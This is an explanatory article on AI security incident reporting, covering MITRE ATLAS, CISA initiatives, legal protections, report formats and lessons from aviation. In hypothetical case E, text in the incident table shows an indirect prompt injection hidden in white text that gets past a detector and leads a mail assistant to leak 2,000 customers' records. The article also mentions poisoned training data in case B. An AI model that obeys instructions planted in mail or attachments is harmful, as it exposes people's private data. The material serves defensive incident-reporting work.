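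ATLAS is easy to misuse as a scorecard. A company might colour each technique green when it has a countermeasure and report that it has covered 80% of them. This treats every technique as equally likely and equally harmful, and the remaining 20% might include the only attack the company will face. Counting the case studies under each technique doesn't solve the problem, because many describe researchers' exercises rather than real attacks.

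### Where companies can share reports

MITRE also runs AI Incident Sharing, launched in October 2024. Companies submit reports confidentially, and MITRE distributes anonymised information to a group of trusted contributors. This should suit companies that would never report an attack publicly under their own names. But MITRE does not appear to have published how many reports the group has received or whether a warning has ever prevented an attack. MITRE's more visible product is the growing collection of ATLAS case studies.

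In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, after two exercises with companies and other governments. The playbook lists the details that a company should voluntarily send to CISA about an AI incident or vulnerability, and explains how the agency may pass them on. It doesn't contain a collection of incidents, and CISA does not appear to have said how many reports the playbook has prompted.

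The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a more permanent body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) led by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies in industries such as finance and water use ISACs to exchange warnings. In February 2026, a CISA official, Nick Andersen, described the plan for the AI-ISAC as a "pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He also said that the government did not want to duplicate private groups' existing work. The center does not appear to have launched by November.

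A private organisation also uses the name AI-ISAC. It is separate from the planned government centre, so its existence doesn't mean the government has carried out that part of the Action Plan.

The government did launch a different body in July 2026. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes Gold Eagle, a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon that deals with the large number of software flaws AI models can now find. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the system takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates before CISA's existing disclosure programme handles them. This may help a software company that receives 500 AI-written reports about the same flaw, but it wouldn't help the bank in case A, whose problem is an attack on its own model.

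Also in July, CISA created ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils where government and critical infrastructure operators can exchange information. It covers threats of every kind, and *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it has authority to run for an initial two years. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency, which would give AI a clearer place in this system. However, the White House has given CISA no visible role in its new AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) think this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

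The largest developers have their own channel for sharing threat information, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. A group this small can exchange sensitive details more easily than a public body can, and its members face similar attacks. Anthropic has said that other companies' sightings supported some of its claims about distillation, so developers do exchange such evidence, though not necessarily through the Forum. The smaller provider in case C isn't a member and has to rely on what the large companies choose to publish.

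For some attacks, an existing industry group may be more suitable than a new AI body. Banks already exchange fraud warnings through the financial sector's ISAC, where the bank in case A would find more organisations facing the same fraudster than among AI developers. The group would only need a way to record that the fraudster had exploited a model.

### Legal protection for sharing

The main US protection for companies that share threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators" if they share them in the way the law requires. It also lets competitors exchange indicators for security purposes without breaking antitrust rules, and it exempts what companies send the government from freedom of information requests. In return, companies must remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

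The law protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information about an attack, but not over the attack itself. If the company in case E sent the malicious email to other companies, nobody could sue it for that, but its customers could still sue over their leaked records. The Act's definition of an indicator includes methods of exploiting a vulnerability, which probably covers that email. Case C is less certain because the law excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. The competitor was a business customer, but a cautious lawyer might still hesitate over an attack that consisted of paid queries.

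Companies also can't be sure the protection will last. Congress let the law expire at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and extended it again in early 2026, but only until 30 September 2026. A company that wants to rely on the law now has to check that it is in force on the day it shares information. Sharing groups take years to build trust, and short extensions make it harder for a company's lawyers to approve a long-term commitment.

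### What a useful report contains

For their taxonomy, Bieringer and colleagues asked twelve experts which details they would want in a report of an AI security incident. Half wanted the type of model, and half wanted evidence of the attacker's intent. A quarter wanted the security measures already in place, and a quarter an assessment of whether the incident could affect other systems.

In the resulting form, the vulnerability part covers the model and its version, its intended use, the origin of its data, weights and code, and the method of attack. The incident part covers what happened on one occasion, including who had access to what, which defences the attacker got past and what harm followed. If 30 companies suffer the same attack, they can all link their incidents to one vulnerability description. The supply-chain fields would be especially valuable in case B, because they would show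 which other companies had used the same supplier.

General reports of AI incidents often frustrate security specialists because they leave out the details needed to respond to an attack. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI blog, explains this frustration with the example of people who change their faces to become invisible to a home security camera. To respond, the manufacturer has to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it and which other cameras share the same parts. How many people know it also affects whether the manufacturer should warn the public before it has a fix.

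Standards bodies have made more progress on a general AI incident form than on one for security. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes how to build directories of databases and reporting formats, with a name, address and contact for each entry. Part 2 (ETSI, 2026) is a general incident form based on the OECD's work. It has fields for severity, harm and whether the incident was intentional, but no separate fields for the attack technique or the defences in place. Those belong in Part 3, the "security container", which was not among the recent publications on ETSI's *TC SAI* page in June 2026, so companies may have to wait for an official security form.

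Reports on incidents involving AI agents need more fields, which Pustozerova and colleagues proposed in September 2026 after consulting 23 experts. A report, like the logs they recommend, should cover both what the agent could do and what it did, including how much freedom it was designed to have and how much it used in the incident. The next table combines the two schemes in a short report on case E, with invented details.

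| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 9 November 2026; noticed on 12 November |
| System | Mail assistant built on a hosted language model; exact version attached |
| Intended use | Summarising mail and answering customers' questions |
| Attack | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) in white text at the end of an email |
| Attacker's access | Could send mail to a public address; had no account |
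| Evidence of intent | Yes. The text told the assistant to send customer records to an outside address. |
| Defences in place | An injection detector, which passed the email; no check on outgoing mail |
| Autonomy | By design, could send mail without approval; did so once |
| Tools | 12 available; used mail reading, customer search and mail sending |
| Identity and delegation | An employee asked for a summary; the assistant used its own account, which could read all customer records |
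| Outside data and memory | One email, copy kept; no changes to memory |
| Harm | Names and national identity numbers of 2,000 customers leaked |
| Security impact | Confidentiality (the leak) and integrity (the summary left out the email) |
| Could it affect others? | Yes, any assistant that reads outside mail, can search private records and can send mail without approval |

Another company could act on this without seeing the email, by checking whether its own assistant has the same three abilities and uses an account with access to every customer. Other customers of the same detector would also learn from the entry on defences that an email got past it. The developers of the detector and the language model would need the email's exact wording, which the attacked company could send them privately.

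The last row is the hardest to complete. Bieringer and colleagues found that coders disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems, and noted that there is no standard way to assess this. Some people who tried the form found it bureaucratic, or said it asked for things they didn't know or wouldn't want to share. Language models don't yet fill in the form well enough to save people the work. When ChatGPT filled it in, its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, compared with 0.71 among the humans.

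A form can also be too short. If the company in case E reported only "data leak, 2,000 customers affected", the report would take a minute to write, but nobody could learn from it. A reasonable compromise might be to require a description of the attack, the attacker's access, the defences, the harm and the possible effect on others, and leave the rest optional.

### How reports can do damage

The records that explain an attack can contain the secrets the attacker wanted, and a thief who broke into the organization that collects reports could take the logs of many companies at once. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the smaller amount it should disclose. They suggest disclosing different versions to the public, to people who need to reproduce the attack, and to courts.

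They also warn that someone could attack a company just to make it file a report. For example, a competitor might trigger a minor incident, hoping the published report would describe the victim's system. An attacker who knows the reporting rules could also design an attack to stay below the reporting threshold or leave nothing to record in the required fields.

A report may contain the attack it describes. If the company attaches the original email from case E, and the reporting body uses an AI agent to sort its reports, the agent will read the hidden instruction too and might send other companies' reports to the attacker. The reporting body would need to treat every attachment as hostile and block outgoing email for any agent that reads reports.

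Even if a reporting body publishes only totals, they can reveal individual cases. Suppose it publishes the number of model weight thefts in each industry, but only when there are at least five. A company that wants to know whether its one rival has suffered a theft files four false reports. If the body publishes a total of five, there was one real report, and the company can guess who filed it. If the body publishes nothing, the rival reported no theft. Pustozerova and colleagues include the use of false reports to learn about competitors among the risks they describe. A reporting body could reduce this risk by checking who files each report and counting each organisation once.

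The reporting body could also add random noise to the totals. Under a standard called differential privacy, adding or removing one report may change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where the reporting body chooses ε. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and the usual method typically changes a total by about one. This hardly affects a total of 300, but a total of two might be published as one or three, and most categories of attacks on AI would probably have totals that small. Broader categories would have larger totals and protect victims better, but a bank would learn much less from "security incident at a financial firm" than from "evasion of a card fraud model".

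### The aviation model

Aviation has dealt with some of these problems for decades. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report listed events within 72 hours, and provides a voluntary channel for other events. An event that endangered an aircraft can be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The authorities remove names from the reports and use the information to improve safety. Employers generally may not punish staff for honest mistakes, although this "just culture" does not protect people who deliberately break rules or are grossly negligent.

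Pustozerova and colleagues cite the regulation as evidence that reporting can be mandatory while the people who report are protected. They contrast it with the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing intellectual property has led to under-reporting. AI companies have similar fears about their models, and would probably leave details out of their reports if a reporting system didn't address those fears.

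The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot who narrowly misses another aircraft usually knows it, while the bank in case A may never know that anyone fooled its model. Most aviation reports also concern mistakes and faults, such as engine failures, that don't become more likely when their causes are published, whereas publishing the cause of case E could help the next attacker. Removing names also gives an AI developer with four competitors less protection than it gives a pilot among thousands.

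An engineer at a lender who reports a backdoor may be safe from dismissal, but the lender could still lose customers or face lawsuits if its name became public. A reporting system for AI modelled on aviation's would therefore need to protect organisations as well as staff, at least when they report promptly and have not ignored known dangers. It would also help if the body that received the reports did not impose the fines. In the United States, for example, pilots can report to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them.

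In case B, such a body could act on a report from the lender's engineer without naming the lender. It could give the supplier's other customers the supplier's name and the suspicious loan amounts, and ask them to check their models. It could publish a general account months later, once those customers had removed the poisoned records.
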